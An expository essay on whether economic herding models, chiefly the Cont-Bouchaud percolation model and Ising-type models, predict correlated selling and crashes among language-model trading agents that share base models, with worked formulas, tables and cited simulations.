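# Herding models and correlated failures among AI trading agents that share training

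## The question and the ideas it rests on

In economics, herding means that traders buy together or sell together. Economists and physicists have studied it with mathematical models since at least the 1990s. In these models, traders who influence one another move prices much further than the same number of traders deciding independently. Some traders are now software agents that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to decide what to buy and sell. These agents have many different owners, but many run on the same few language models. It is unclear whether the older herding models describe what happens when these agents trade.

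Suppose that 5,000 people each own such an agent, that all the agents run on the same language model, and that each holds 300 shares of the same company. A news feed reports that regulators are investigating the company's accounts, and within a minute every agent has read the report. The owners don't know one another, and no agent can see what the others are doing. If each agent still concludes that its owner should sell all 300 shares, 1.5 million shares go up for sale almost at once.

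Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report of an accounting investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77% of cases, and nearly every sale covered the whole position. They then put simulated agents with these measured habits into a simulated market. The false report drove the price at least 5% below the asset's true value in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The 200 agents held only 60,000 shares in total, while a single large seller in the same market could sell twice as many over ten minutes and lower the price by just 2.6%. The agents moved the price more because their orders all arrived within four minutes, faster than bargain hunters could absorb them. The simulated stock was thinly traded, so these agent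 counts don't carry over to a company the size of Microsoft.

### The question, and what would count as a failure

A base model is the trained language model on which many separately deployed agents run. A model family is all the agents in a market that run on the same base model or close versions of it. The question is whether the herding models correctly predict how often prices will move sharply, and by how much, when agents from a few model families read the same news and trade.

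The outcome to watch for is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same harmful trade at about the same time, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out. To identify one, an investigator needs a way to tell whether trades are the same and whether they are harmful.

Economists already have a usable test of sameness. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny proposed in 1992:

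H = |p − p̄| − A

Here p is the share of buyers among the traders in a group who traded a given stock in a given period, and p̄ is the average of that share over all stocks. A is the average gap between p and p̄ that would arise by chance if every trader decided independently. Suppose 100 agents of one family trade a stock in a five-minute window, 90 of them sell, and p̄ is 0.5. Then |p − p̄| is 0.40 and A is about 0.04, so H, the difference, is about 0.36. This means that about 36 more agents per hundred sold than would be expected if they had decided independently. For comparison, H was about 2.7 per hundred for American pension-fund managers in the late 1980s.

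The measure has known weaknesses. It counts traders but ignores how much each one trades, which matters when agents sell entire positions. Its results also depend on the time window. Quarterly data suited pension funds, but agents that decide every few minutes need a window of minutes.

Agreement alone is not a failure, though. If the company has falsified its accounts, selling is the right response and the price ought to fall. A natural measure of harm is whether the agents' owners end up worse off than if they had held their shares. This can happen even when the news is true. When Wang and Saxena let the true value drop by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value, and their owners finished four to six percentage points behind an investor who held. Nobody can look up the true value in a real market, so the practical sign of harm is a price that falls and then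 recovers, with the sellers missing the recovery. One such rebound proves little because fresh good news could also cause it, but a pattern of high H followed by reversal over many events would be hard to explain that way.

### How orders move prices

A share's price moves when buy and sell orders don't balance. Excess demand is buy orders minus sell orders in a period. Market depth, written L, is the excess demand needed to move the price by one unit. *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (Cont and Bouchaud, 1997) uses the simplest account, in which each trader buys one share (+1), sells one (−1) or waits (0), and the price change is the sum of these choices divided by L. This linear rule is an approximation that works best for small imbalances. Depth can also shrink as prices become more volatile. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, L starts at 2,500 shares per dollar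 and can fall to a fifth of that. A return is the price change as a fraction of the price, so a fall from $100 to $96 is a return of −4%.

If 10,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, their orders cancel on average. In any one period the typical imbalance is about 100 shares, because it grows only with the square root of the number of traders. At a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar, that moves the price by four cents. If all 10,000 instead follow a single coin toss, the imbalance is 10,000 shares every time and the price moves by four dollars. Both cases have the same number of traders, each equally unpredictable, and differ only in the dependence between their decisions.

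The coin example is a case of the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent random quantities, none large enough to dominate, follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, however the separate quantities are distributed. Extreme totals are then very rare. If daily returns were normally distributed, a return five standard deviations (five times the typical deviation) from the average would occur about once in 7,000 years.

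The distribution of real returns has fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than a normal distribution allows. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. The fourth power makes extreme values dominate the average, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution. Cont and Bouchaud give a range of 2 to 50 for daily returns and higher values for intraday returns.

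Returns can have fat tails even if traders don't affect one another. A few enormous traders could swamp the rest, as Benoit Mandelbrot's early theory of price changes would allow, but then the measured variance of returns would keep growing as more data came in, and in practice it settles down. Calm and turbulent periods could also alternate, which does fatten the tails, but Cont and Bouchaud report that a good deal of excess kurtosis remains after statisticians allow for this alternation. They conclude that dependence between traders is essential to the explanation. That seems right, but traders' decisions can be dependent without imitation, as when ten thousand traders all follow the same coin toss.

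Very little dependence is enough. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write down the arithmetic for trading agents. Let each of N agents make an error with variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two agents (0 if one error gives no clue to another, 1 if they are identical). The variance of the average error is

v(1 − ρ)/N + vρ

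The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second stays the same. If the 10,000 coin-tossers have a correlation of just 0.01, too small to notice by watching any two of them, the typical imbalance rises from 100 shares to about 1,000.

### What copies of a model share

A language-model trading agent is a program in which a language model makes the trading decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides such agents into four parts: perception (taking in prices, news and company filings), memory of past events and trades, reasoning, and execution, which turns a decision into an order. The language model does the reasoning and often helps with the other parts. Ordinary investors can already use such agents through Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, which lets customers connect an agent of their choice to a separate account,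 where it can place orders without the owner's input on each trade. Customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts by September 2026. The Bank of England and members of the US Congress have raised the danger of agents making similar trades at the same time.

Agents built on the same base model share its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. They therefore also share the effects of its training data and of preference tuning, a later stage in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ross and colleagues suggest that either the data or the tuning could make models trade alike, but leave open which one does. Both can also make models from different families similar, because developers train on overlapping text and tune for similar preferences.

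Wang and Saxena's experiments show how specific an inherited behavior can be. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when given that tweet, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. Every agent on that model would share both its protection against the old hoax and its exposure to a new one.

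Much else can differ from one agent to the next:

- Instructions. Robinhood's own examples include a long-term investor who wants a balanced portfolio and an active trader who buys stocks that have fallen too far. After a bad headline these two might well take opposite sides.
- Portfolio. An agent that owns none of a stock has none to sell. DeepSeek's willingness to sell after a price fall depended heavily on whether its position was already losing money.
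- Tools and memory. One agent may check a second news source or recall an earlier false alarm, and another may do neither.
- Random sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws among them at random, so two copies with identical inputs can still give different answers.

Sampling offers less protection against herding than it appears to. If 1,000 agents each sell with probability 0.77, the number that sell will nearly always lie between 730 and 810, because the draws are independent and their variations mostly cancel. Giving agents different instructions could help more, because instructions can change the probability itself, but how much more is an open question. Wang and Saxena tried a second prompt, in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution, and DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each kind of bad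 news. But urging caution hardly discourages selling, so there is little reason to expect the same result from an agent told to buy bargains.

### Three causes of acting alike

Traders may act alike because they copy one another, respond the same way to the same input, or react to a price that others have moved.

A trader can copy others only if it can observe what they do. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors who have each looked into an emerging market. Twenty think it worth investing in and 80 do not, so if they pooled their views, they would stay out. But suppose the first few to decide come from the 20. Some of the 80 take those purchases as evidence and invest too. This persuades others, until most of the 100 have invested, even though most of them initially thought it was a bad idea.

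Investors can share a response without any contact with one another. If interest rates jump, many will separately decide to hold fewer shares. The agents in the opening scene are another example, since each would have sold even if no other agent had existed.

Selling because the price is falling is an intermediate case, since the trader is responding to other people's sales without knowing who sold or why. In tests with no headline, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money, whereas Luna never traded on price alone. In the simulated market, a large sale that lowered the price by 2.6% on its own became a crash in 94% of runs when 300 DeepSeek agents were present. Luna's agents added nothing to the fall, although they could start a crash when a headline told them to sell.

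Economists usually divide herding into two kinds. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it intentional when investors set out to copy others, so that knowing what others have done reverses their decision. They call it spurious when people with similar problems and similar information make similar choices. They class momentum trading, which is buying what has risen and selling what has fallen, as intentional herding. It is better treated separately here, because an agent can do it without knowing that other traders exist.

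They also judge spurious herding to be efficient, because everyone has responded sensibly to the facts. That judgement fits AI agents badly because it assumes that the common response is a good one, or at least that people's mistakes differ enough to cancel out. Copies of one base model may share the same mistake. Ross and colleagues fed every agent in a simulated market the same misleading commentary. When language models did all the trading apart from market-making, prices strayed five to seven times further from true value than in a market of random traders. This herding was spurious by the textbook definition, but it was inefficient.

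The causes of similar trades are very hard to separate in trading records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that earlier empirical work had looked for clusters of similar trades and labelled them herding, although a common reaction to a public announcement would look the same. Researchers can test these causes separately in language-model agents, which they could not do with human traders. They can give the same model the headline without the price fall, the price fall without the headline, or a report of other agents' trades with neither, and count how often it sells.

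The distinction matters in practice. Wang and Saxena tested a rule under which agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The rule removed the agents' effect on the price after the fake headline, but it had no effect in the two scenarios where the trouble began with a falling price.

The two families of herding models also assume different causes. In the Cont-Bouchaud model, random links join traders into groups that act as one, which represents copying. Ising-type models, which use mathematics from the physics of magnets, include both the influence of traders on each other and an outside influence that affects all of them alike, so they can represent both copying and a shared response. In their simplest forms, neither family lets the price affect the traders. If agents built on one base model crash a market because they share a response, a model of copying might still reproduce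 the size of the crash. But a regulator who trusted that model might try to prevent the next crash by hiding traders' orders from each other, which would not stop the agents from selling.

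## The Cont-Bouchaud model: clusters of traders who act as one

Cont and Bouchaud wanted to show that copying alone can produce fat tails, in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Economists had already built models of copying in which traders decide one at a time, each after watching the ones before. Cont and Bouchaud thought this unrealistic for a stock market, where many orders arrive together. André Orléan had proposed a model in which traders don't decide in sequence and each is equally inclined to imitate every other, but its returns follow either a normal distribution or one with two peaks, neither of which matches real returns. So Cont and Bouchaud divided the traders into groups of very different sizes. Members of a group always act together, independently of the other groups. The model circulated as a preprint from 1997, and the final version appeared in 2000.

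### Building the market

The model describes a market of N traders in a single share. In each period, a trader buys one share with probability a, sells one with probability a, or waits with probability 1 − 2a. Buying and selling are equally likely, so excess demand is zero on average. The average number of active traders is 2aN, written N_order. Cont and Bouchaud put it at 100 to 1,000 for fifteen minutes of trading on a busy market such as the New York Stock Exchange.

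The model then links each pair of traders with probability c/N, independently of every other pair. Each trader has N − 1 possible partners, so the average number of links per trader is close to c, the coordination number. In a market of 10,000 traders with c = 0.9, each pair has a 0.009% chance of a link, and about 41% of traders have no links.

A cluster consists of all the traders who can reach one another along links. If A has a link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C have never met. The whole cluster buys, sells or waits as one, with the same probabilities a, a and 1 − 2a whatever its size. The return is the sum of the clusters' orders divided by market depth:

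r = (W₁φ₁ + W₂φ₂ + W₃φ₃ + …) / L

Here W is the number of traders in a cluster, and φ is +1 if the cluster buys, −1 if it sells and 0 if it waits. When a cluster of 500 traders sells, the price moves as far as it would if one trader sold 500 shares.

A link between two traders means that they agree, for whatever reason. Cont and Bouchaud suggest that a cluster could be the investors in one mutual fund, whose manager decides for all of them. Eguíluz and Zimmermann, who extend the model in *Transmission of Information and Herd Behavior* (2000), add that traders might also act in unison because they use similar tools for analysis. This interpretation makes the model more relevant to AI agents, but it only justifies adding up the orders by cluster. The cluster sizes still come from random links between pairs of traders, and nearly all of the model's results depend on those sizes.

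### Why cluster sizes follow a power law

We can find the size of a trader's cluster by starting with that trader, following its links to its neighbours, then following theirs, and keeping a count of the traders found but not yet checked. Each check takes one trader off the count and adds c new ones on average. If c is well below 1, the count shrinks and the search soon ends. At c = 1 the additions balance the removals on average, so the count moves up and down with no trend, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler usually goes broke quickly but occasionally lasts an extremely long time. For large s, the probability of going broke at exactly the s-th bet falls as s^(−3/2), and so does the probability that a randomly chosen trader belongs to a cluster of s members.

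This search finds large clusters more often than small ones, because a large cluster has more members to start from. Counting each cluster once means dividing by s, which gives

P(s) ∝ s^(−5/2)

This relationship is a power law. Clusters of 100 traders are about 300 times rarer than clusters of 10, and clusters of 1,000 are about 300 times rarer again.

Just below c = 1, the count loses 1 − c traders per check on average. Over s checks, the random ups and downs amount to about √s, while the steady loss amounts to (1 − c)s. The loss wins once s is well above 1/(1 − c)², and larger clusters become exponentially rare. The exact probability that a random trader's cluster has s members is

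e^(−cs) (cs)^(s−1) / s!

For large s, with c close to 1, this multiplies the power law by roughly exp(−(1 − c)²s/2). *Power-laws in economy and finance* (Bouchaud, 2000) gives the same cut-off apart from the constant, once a sign error in the preprint is corrected. The cut-off begins at clusters of about 200 members when c = 0.9 and about 20,000 when c = 0.99.

Physicists call the study of such clusters percolation. At the critical point, c = 1, a small change can affect the whole system. Near this point, one extra link can join two clusters that each contain thousands of traders.

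Returns follow the cluster sizes less closely when more clusters trade at once. If a is so small that at most one cluster acts in a period, the return is that cluster's size divided by L, and the tail of the returns has the same shape as the tail of the sizes. With many active clusters, purchases and sales partly cancel, and the distribution of returns is closer to normal. Sornette, Stauffer and Takayasu, in *Market Fluctuations* (1999), point out that some studies of real markets find the same shift over longer time periods, which include more trades.

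### How fat the tails become

Cont and Bouchaud's main quantitative result ties excess kurtosis, written κ, to the coordination number and the flow of orders:

κ = (2c + 1) / [N_order (1 − c/2) A(c) (1 − c)³]

A(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all cluster sizes add up to 1. In their example, Cont and Bouchaud take A(c) to be about 1/2 near c = 1 and get an excess kurtosis of around 10 for c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders.

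Their own appendices imply a different value. By the definition given there, A(c) works out to be the average number of traders per cluster. The appendices also show that N traders form about N(1 − c/2) clusters, so the average is 1/(1 − c/2), which rises from 1 at c = 0 to 2 at c = 1. The terms A(c) and (1 − c/2) therefore cancel:

κ = (2c + 1) / [N_order (1 − c)³]

For c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders per period, the numerator is 2.8 and the denominator is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the excess kurtosis is 2.8, roughly a quarter of the published figure. The table gives other values for the same number of orders.

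| Coordination number c | Average size of a trader's own cluster | Typical excess demand (shares) | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 316 | 2,980 |

As c rises from 0 to 0.9, typical excess demand triples, while excess kurtosis rises 2,800-fold. At a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar, the typical price move grows from a little over one cent to four cents. Someone who watched this market on ordinary days would notice a bit more movement but could easily miss how much more likely an extreme day had become.

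The reason is that a few of the largest clusters dominate the fourth moment. The variance of excess demand is N_order/(1 − c), and its fourth moment exceeds that of a normal distribution with the same variance by N_order(2c + 1)/(1 − c)⁵. Dividing this excess by the square of the variance leaves (1 − c)³ in the denominator.

The value for c = 0.99 holds only in a market of many millions of traders, because the formula treats N as infinite and clusters at that setting can have tens of thousands of members. A smaller market would limit how large the clusters could grow.

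The formula also implies that halving the flow of orders doubles the excess kurtosis. Cont and Bouchaud cite evidence that returns on small firms' shares, which attract fewer orders, have fatter tails, even after allowing for changes in volatility. This agrees with the model, though small firms differ from large ones in many other ways.

### The giant cluster

Above c = 1, the search for a trader's cluster may never run out. One giant cluster then contains a fixed fraction S of all traders, however large the market is. Newman, in *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003), gives a short argument for its size. A trader stays outside the giant cluster only if all of its neighbours are outside too. With c links on average, the chance that none of them leads into the giant cluster is exp(−cS). This must equal the fraction of traders outside, 1 − S, and so

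S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation, and a positive solution appears only when c exceeds 1. At c = 1.1, the positive solution is about 0.176, so in a market of 10,000 traders about 1,760 make the same trade. If they sell, the price falls by about 70 cents at a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar.

Cont and Bouchaud interpret a sale by the giant cluster as a crash and a purchase as a boom. This makes sense within the model, since no other cluster is nearly large enough to take the other side. But it needs an extra assumption, because if c stayed at 1.1 and a tenth of the traders were active in each period, the giant cluster would sell in one period out of twenty. With fifteen-minute periods, that is more than one crash per trading day.

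Cont and Bouchaud therefore suppose that the giant cluster breaks up soon after it forms. They note that herding tends to be stronger when investors are uncertain, which could raise c to 1, and they suggest that price movements could lower it again. They leave both effects for later work.

### What the model leaves out

Traders in the model receive no news and each cluster decides at random, so the model cannot represent a headline that reaches everyone at once. Read literally, it also treats the 5,000 agents in the opening example as independent, because they have no contact with one another and c is therefore zero. It would predict almost no herding among them, even though they all sell.

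The share has no underlying value, so a price that falls because a large cluster sold has no tendency to recover, and the model gives no way to tell a harmful fall from a justified one. Traders also do not react to the price, so a fall never causes further selling.

Finally, the model is static. It describes the clusters at one moment but not how they form or dissolve, so it cannot explain why turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. It also doesn't explain why c would stay near 1.

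Cont and Bouchaud deliberately excluded star-shaped markets, in which one party has a link to everyone. Their example of such a party is the auctioneer of economic theory, an imaginary official who collects everyone's orders before setting a price. They wanted information to be spread among the traders, which they considered more realistic. Links in their model form at random, so the number of links per trader follows a Poisson distribution, in which very high counts are extremely rare. At c = 0.9, fewer than one in 2,000 markets of 10,000 traders would contain a trader with ten links. A base model that runs thousands of agents, however, looks more like the centre of a star.

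### Measured tails are thinner than the model's

Researchers usually describe a fat tail by an exponent α, where the chance of a return larger than x falls as x^(−α). A larger α means a thinner tail. At c = 1 the model gives α = 3/2. This is one less than 5/2, the exponent for cluster sizes, because α refers to all returns beyond a threshold, while 5/2 refers to clusters of one particular size.

This looked like a success in 1997, when Cont and Bouchaud cited exponents of 1.4 to 1.6, with an exponential cut-off, for a wide variety of stocks and indexes. Better data soon gave higher exponents. Gopikrishnan and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998), used every trade on the three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995 and found 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, in *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations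 of individual companies* (1999), added daily records for about 16,000 companies from 1962 to 1996 and found an exponent near 3 for returns over any period from five minutes to about 16 days.

With α = 3/2, a return ten times as big is about 32 times rarer, while with α = 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. So at its critical point, the model makes the most extreme moves far too common compared with moderately large ones. The exponent is not exactly 3 in every market, and Bouchaud mentions a value close to 5 for the S&P 500 index in 1991–1995. Cont's later list of market regularities, quoted in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023), puts the exponent between two and five for most data, a range entirely above 3/2.

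Bouchaud's partial defence is that if c is a little below 1, the exponential cut-off bends the tail downwards, so the exponent measured over a limited range will be larger than 3/2. This is probably not enough, because Gopikrishnan and colleagues found their power law over returns from two to a hundred standard deviations, and an exponential cut-off should produce a visible bend somewhere in a range that wide.

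An exponent of 3 also creates a problem for the kurtosis formula. The fourth moment is infinite whenever α is 4 or less, so the excess kurtosis measured from real returns would have no fixed value and would tend to grow with the length of the record. A match between the formula and a measured value is therefore weak evidence for the model.

### Attempts at repair

Bouchaud calls the need to assume a c close to 1 the model's "one major drawback". In the original work, Cont and Bouchaud argue that c only has to lie within a certain range and need not equal 1 exactly, but the corrected formula makes that range narrow. They give an excess kurtosis between 2 and 50 for daily returns. With 1,000 orders per period, this requires c to be between 0.89 and 0.96, and with 100,000 orders, between roughly 0.975 and 0.992. A market with more orders therefore has to be closer to the critical point to have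 equally fat tails, and the model has no mechanism that moves it there.

In *Self-Organized Percolation Model for Stock Market Fluctuations* (1999), Stauffer and Sornette removed the tuning by letting the connections vary, reasoning that traders copy each other more at some times than at others. They placed traders at random on a square grid, where neighbours form clusters, and averaged the results as the occupied share of the grid rose from 1% to 59%, just short of the critical point. The power law appeared because most large clusters arise while the market is close to that point, but α was still only about 1.5.

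To raise it, they made large clusters trade less often, as cautious pension funds might, which gave about 2.5. This change also let them raise the occupied share to 99%. Clusters covering nearly the whole grid then produced rare moves well above the power law, which they compared to the crashes of 1929 and 1987.

Stauffer and Sornette brought α to about 2.9 with another change, assuming that the price moves with the square root of excess demand instead of in proportion to it. Doubling the return then takes four times the excess demand, which doubles α. So the better exponent comes mainly from an assumption about how prices respond to orders and has little to do with how traders copy each other.

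The exponent α also depends on the grid. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* (Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, 2007), a review, reports that varying connections and a square-root response together give α = 2.9 in two dimensions, 3.3 in three, and 4 in the limit that corresponds to Cont and Bouchaud's random links. With random links, then, one can get α = 3 by fixing c at 1, but avoiding that tuning gives α = 4. The review suggests that two or three dimensions suit a city or a bank building, but software agents have no such geography.

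Chang and Stauffer (1999), in *Fundamental judgement in Cont-Bouchaud Herding model of market fluctuations*, added an underlying value to the model, which had lacked one. In simulations of this type, clusters are more likely to sell when the price is above that value and to buy when it is below. The price then stays near the value, but the distribution of price jumps hardly changes, because the size of a jump depends on the size of the cluster and the new rule mostly affects the jump's direction. If real bargain hunters behaved this way, they would help a price recover from a crash without making the crash much smaller.

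Eguíluz and Zimmermann let the clusters form and dissolve. At each step, their simulation picks one agent at random. With probability a, that agent buys or sells, its whole cluster does the same, and the cluster then breaks up into single agents. Otherwise, the agent gains a link to another agent, and this link represents the spread of a rumour. With 10,000 agents and an average of 99 new links between trades, the coordination number settled around 0.78 and only occasionally rose above 1. Returns still had fat tails. When rumours spread faster than a critical rate relative to trading, very large returns became more common than the power law implies.

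This explains how c can rise and fall without anyone setting it, but it makes the exponent worse. A large cluster has more members for the simulation to pick, so it trades more often, and α drops to about 0.5. D'Hulst and Rodgers, in *Exact Solution of a Model for Crowding and Information Transmission in Financial Markets* (1999), showed that the model still needs tuning, because trades of all sizes appear only if a is very small. The model therefore leaves the value of a unexplained instead of the value of c.

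Samanidou and colleagues report that economists remain uneasy about the approach. One complaint is that it takes known results about clusters from physics and gives the quantities economic names. Another is that the many improved versions produce realistic returns only under very specific settings. The second complaint is more serious, as the trouble with the square root shows. Still, the model has so few parts that it is easy to work out what each one does, which is why Cont and Bouchaud preferred it to a more elaborate simulation. It shows convincingly that scattered agreement between pairs of traders can produce enormous joint orders, but it is much less convincing as a way to estimate how often a real market will crash.

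*Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (Hashimoto and Izumi, 2025) also casts doubt on whether copying is the main cause of fat tails. Hashimoto and Izumi built an artificial market in which they could switch on or off very unequal wealth among traders (which leads to very unequal orders), reaction to past prices, and herding, in which traders drift towards the majority's mood. They compared the tails of the returns under all eight combinations with those of 18 real stocks. Each ingredient made the simulation more realistic, but reaction to price had the largest effect, and unequal orders amplified it. This is not a direct test of the Cont-Bouchaud model, because the herding spreads through moods and has no fixed clusters. Since a cluster trades like one very large trader, the unequal orders may be the closer equivalent. If so, clusters matter most when other traders react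 to the price moves the clusters cause, which the Cont-Bouchaud model leaves out.

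## Ising-type models: imitation, shared pressure and the critical point

The Cont-Bouchaud model has no news, and linked traders in it always agree. Ising-type models can include news and let linked traders disagree, so they are a more natural starting point for modeling agents that read the same headline.

The Ising model originally described magnets. Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, trace it to Wilhelm Lenz, who formulated it in 1920, and Ernst Ising, who solved a simple version in 1925. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs it at random. By the early 1970s, researchers had begun to apply the same mathematics to opinions. In a market, "up" means buying and "down" means selling.

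### One equation for the whole market

In every period, each agent either buys one share (+1) or sells one (−1). The average of these choices is m, so m = 0.5 means 75% of agents buy and 25% sell. In the simplest version, all agents can observe m, and the pull towards buying is Jm + h. The coupling, J, measures how strongly others' choices pull an agent towards the same choice. The common field, h, pushes all agents equally, as shared news or a bias learned in shared training would.

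Agents follow this pull imperfectly. The probability that an agent buys is

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(Jm + h)))

where β measures how reliably agents follow the pull. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very large β they almost always do what the pull favours. In a language-model agent, random sampling would be one source of this noise.

An agent's average choice is its probability of buying minus its probability of selling. From the formula above, this difference is tanh(β(Jm + h)). The function tanh(x) is S-shaped: it is close to x when x is small and levels off at +1 and −1. In a large market the chance differences between agents cancel out, so m must equal this average:

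m = tanh(β(Jm + h))

The average appears on both sides of the equation because agents respond to it and their choices determine it. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) uses β/2 in place of β, which only changes the units of β.

With no push (h = 0), an even split (m = 0) always solves the equation, but it isn't always stable. If chance produces a small majority m, the agents' next choices average about βJm. Below the critical point, βJ = 1, the majority shrinks each time and disappears, while above it the majority grows until tanh levels off.

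At βJ = 1.1, the market settles at m = 0.5 or m = −0.5, so 7,500 of 10,000 agents are on the same side without any news. At a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar, the imbalance moves the price by two dollars each period.

Near the critical point, even a small push has a large effect. For small h and βJ below 1, the equation gives approximately

m = βh / (1 − βJ)

Take β = 1 and a push of h = 0.01 on 10,000 agents. Without imitation, excess demand is 100 shares, about the size of a chance imbalance. With J = 0.9 it is about 970 shares, and with J = 1 about 3,050. (The approximation breaks down at J = 1, where only the levelling off of tanh keeps the response finite.)

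### Telling imitation from a shared push

A strong push can make nearly all agents act alike without imitation. With β = 1, J = 0 and h = −2, 98% of agents sell. This is how the model would represent the 5,000 agents in the opening example, who never see one another's trades.

A single count of buyers and sellers therefore can't distinguish imitation from a shared push. An average of m = 0.5 could come from βJ = 1.1 with no push, or from βh = 0.55 with no imitation. The two cases respond differently when the push changes.

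Suppose a false news report makes agents sell, and after it is withdrawn they reconsider their positions one at a time. Without imitation, each agent is again equally likely to buy or sell as soon as it reconsiders. With imitation, the agents who are still selling make the others more likely to sell, and recovery takes 1/(1 − βJ) times as long, or ten times as long at βJ = 0.9. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) shows that as a system nears an instability, the variance of its fluctuations grows at the same rate as its recovery time. A market close to its critical point should therefore be more volatile and slower to settle.

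Above the critical point, imitation can keep a majority buying or selling against the news. With β = 1 and J = 1.5, a buying majority includes 93% of agents when the news is neutral. If the news slowly worsens until h = −0.2, 82% still buy. Once h falls past −0.21, the majority collapses and only 4% buy. If the news then returns to neutral, 93% of agents still sell, and buyers regain the majority only when h rises above +0.21. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Without imitation, 40% of agents would buy at h = −0.2, and neutral news would restore an even split.

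Chance could tip the market back sooner. But Bouchaud's 2012 review shows that the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a large market would effectively never recover this way.

Slow recovery doesn't prove imitation, however. Agents also recover slowly if they rarely check the news or if the news fades gradually. A bias learned in training is also part of h, and it lasts as long as the model stays in use. To infer J from market behaviour, an investigator has to know how h varied over the same period, which is much easier in an experiment on language-model agents than in a real market.

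### Agents with different leanings

So far, the agents have differed only by chance. In the random-field Ising model, each agent also has a fixed leaning of its own, which is positive if it is inclined to buy and negative if it is inclined to sell. Among people, private information is one reason for such differences. Let the leanings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the diversity of leanings. An agent buys if its leaning plus h + Jm is above zero, with no further randomness. The average choice is then

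m = 2Φ((h + Jm)/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations.

To find the critical point, start from an even split and add a tiny push h. The agents who switch are those whose leanings lie within h of zero on the selling side. The normal curve has height 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre, so they make up a share h/(σ√(2π)) of the market. Each switch from −1 to +1 changes the total by 2, so m rises by h√(2/π)/σ. This rise adds J times as much to the pull on everyone, which makes more agents switch, and so on. Each round is J√(2/π)/σ times the size of the one before, and the rounds add up to the first response multiplied by

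1 / (1 − J√(2/π)/σ)

The multiplier becomes infinite when J = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. This is the critical coupling.

Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, give the same kind of multiplier for any distribution of leanings. *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling* gives the same critical point for magnets, as a critical spread of 0.798J. The critical coupling printed in Bouchaud's 2012 review is twice σ√(π/2), but this must be a mistake, because the review's own condition for the critical point gives σ√(π/2).

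The table shows how 10,000 agents respond to a push of h = 0.01, with and without imitation.

| Diversity of leanings σ | Response multiplier for J = 1 | Excess demand for J = 0 (shares) | Excess demand for J = 1 (shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 40 | 66 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 80 | 390 |
| 0.81 | 67 | 99 | 2,800 |

The last response is less than 67 times the response without imitation because the multiplier is exact only for extremely small pushes. Even so, reducing the spread from 1 to 0.81 makes the response about seven times larger. A market that lost a fifth of its diversity in this way could still look much the same on a quiet day.

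Lower diversity makes agents act more alike even when none of them imitates the others. With J = 0 and h = −0.1, 54% of agents sell if σ = 1, but 98% sell if σ = 0.05. Agents with nearly identical leanings can therefore switch sides almost together when the news crosses some threshold. They switch back at the same threshold, unlike agents that move together because of imitation.

The multiplier is also the average number of agents that switch in a chain started by one agent. At σ = 1, each agent that switches leads 0.8 others to switch on average, those lead another 0.64, and so on, for a total of about five including the first. Physicists call such a chain an avalanche. At the critical point, the probability that an avalanche involves s agents falls as s^(−3/2), for the same reason as in the search for a trader's cluster. Most avalanches are small, but a few spread through much of the market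 without any large change in the news.

The distribution of avalanche sizes resembles the fat tails of real returns only loosely. Michard and Bouchaud give an exponent of 9/4 across all the avalanches that occur as the push passes through its critical value. If each avalanche moved the price in proportion to its size, the tail exponent α would be 5/4, but the measured value is around 3. Bouchaud concedes in his 2012 review that nobody has a convincing argument for making the comparison precise.

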